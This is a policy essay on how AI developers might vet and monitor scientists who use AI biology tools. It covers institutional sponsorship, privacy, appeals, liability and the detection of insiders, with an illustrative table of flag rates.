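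The proposal is stricter here than its own banking analogy. A bank identifies its customers, but it does not normally turn people away for having no employer. A developer could likewise accept references from two scientists who know an independent researcher's work, or let her ask only a narrow set of questions at first and allow more as her record grows. Both options would take staff time, and an attacker could exploit either, but they would give independent researchers a way to get access.

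Denying people access can also reduce safety. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists who work with dangerous materials at the margins of the usual safety rules. Most of them mean no harm, so the main danger is an accident. If a developer refuses to help them and they turn to an open-weight model, no one will monitor their work or suggest that they stop. A developer could still advise them on safe practice while withholding the more dangerous details.

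### Privacy and appeals

Every design collects information that scientists may have good reason to protect. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Other participants thought a platform run by the American government could deter users abroad. The virologist might more readily trust her unpublished data to a company or an international charity than to a foreign government.

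Bloomfield and colleagues propose the most intrusive checks, but only for the most sensitive data. Level 3 includes a profile of how each person types and moves the cursor, which takes months to build, and level 4 includes facial recognition. Both would help show that the person at the keyboard is the approved one. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer less invasive monitoring where it is enough, such as alerts about unusual downloads, which do not require anyone to read a scientist's work.

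Appeals matter more if developers share their decisions. Feldman and colleagues want developers to keep a common register of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that offenders cannot switch to another developer. One mistaken decision could then shut an innocent scientist out of every major tool. Feldman and colleagues would require human review before a developer removes anyone, but they leave deadlines and appeals to each developer, on the grounds that developers face different threats and have different resources. That is reasonable when a decision applies to only one company, but a shared register also needs a shared process for correcting mistakes.

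Carter and Butchello ask for transparent and consistent criteria but don't propose an appeals process. Bloomfield and colleagues go furthest, proposing guaranteed deadlines and an appeal to a neutral body. They were reacting to the National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data and refusals are hard or impossible to challenge. aghuff would let people see and answer the evidence against them and make the vetting system expire unless Congress renewed it.

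Under the select agent rules, a restricted person cannot win an appeal by showing that she is harmless. An appeal over access to AI would be more useful to the virologist if the reviewer could accept other evidence when she lacks a clearance or works at an unfamiliar institution.

### Who is liable

The banking scheme moves much of the risk from the developer to the institution. Feldman and colleagues see this as a reason for developers to adopt it, since misuse would be traceable to both the user and the employer who vouched for them. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic people could lose access for all its users.

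The threat also gives a university a reason to approve as few people as possible. Sponsoring the virologist would bring a large university little benefit and would put hundreds of its scientists' access at risk. The threat might tempt a university not to report a problem, as happened with Texas A&M's laboratory infection. A developer could reduce both effects by treating an institution that promptly reports misuse more leniently than one that hides it.

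Many existing programmes do not state who is liable for how people use the tool. Lavinda used two separate AI-assisted readings of the ten programmes' public terms. One found that five lacked such a statement, and the other found seven. The readings differed over whether a duty to administer accounts implies legal responsibility, and a university's lawyers could well disagree about this too. OpenAI's contract for biology research is clearer because it makes the customer cover certain claims by third parties, but a small institute might not survive a large claim.

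Small developers worry about liability too. A foundation that shares biological data told Carter and Butchello that it had spent considerable time and legal fees working out its access agreements, and was still worried about liability. Standard agreements would help, and Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for them. But none of these proposals, including standard agreements, would settle who should pay for a disaster.

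### Insiders with real credentials

A scientist with a genuine job, a good record and a plausible project would pass all these entry checks. Feldman and colleagues say that their scheme does not solve this problem, and that someone who probes a tool slowly and carefully may escape notice. The scheme relies on watching users' behaviour over time and acting only after suspicious signs accumulate.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the uses and limits of this approach. Suppose the software can flag an account at most once a month, flags in different months are independent, and a person reviews any account that collects enough flags in a year.

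| | Chance of a flag each month | Chance of at least one flag in a year | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scientist | 2% | 22% | 0.15% |
| Careless misuser | 25% | 97% | 61% |
| Careful insider | 4% | 39% | 1.1% |

If a developer had 300,000 approved biologists and reviewed everyone who was flagged even once, it would review about 65,000 innocent people a year. Waiting for three flags would cut that to about 460 and still catch most careless misusers, but it would miss almost 99 per cent of careful insiders. The developer could use the one-flag threshold for the few people with access to its riskiest tools, because the number of reviews would be manageable.

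Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest looking for particular events, such as a surge of downloads a week before someone leaves a job. They would also plant false records that no legitimate project should need, so that opening one would raise an alarm. They admit that nobody yet has good figures for normal behaviour, and that without them such systems will produce many false alarms.

aghuff argues from the anthrax letters that one check at the start is the wrong model, and that only continuing evaluation catches insiders. The writer doubts that Bruce Ivins sent the letters, but thinks the lesson holds anyway. Continuing evaluation works better when it combines what the developer and the employer can each see, and Feldman and colleagues divide the work between the two for this reason. An agreement between developer and employer would need to say what each must tell the other and how soon,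 because a warning that stays with the employer will not close an account.
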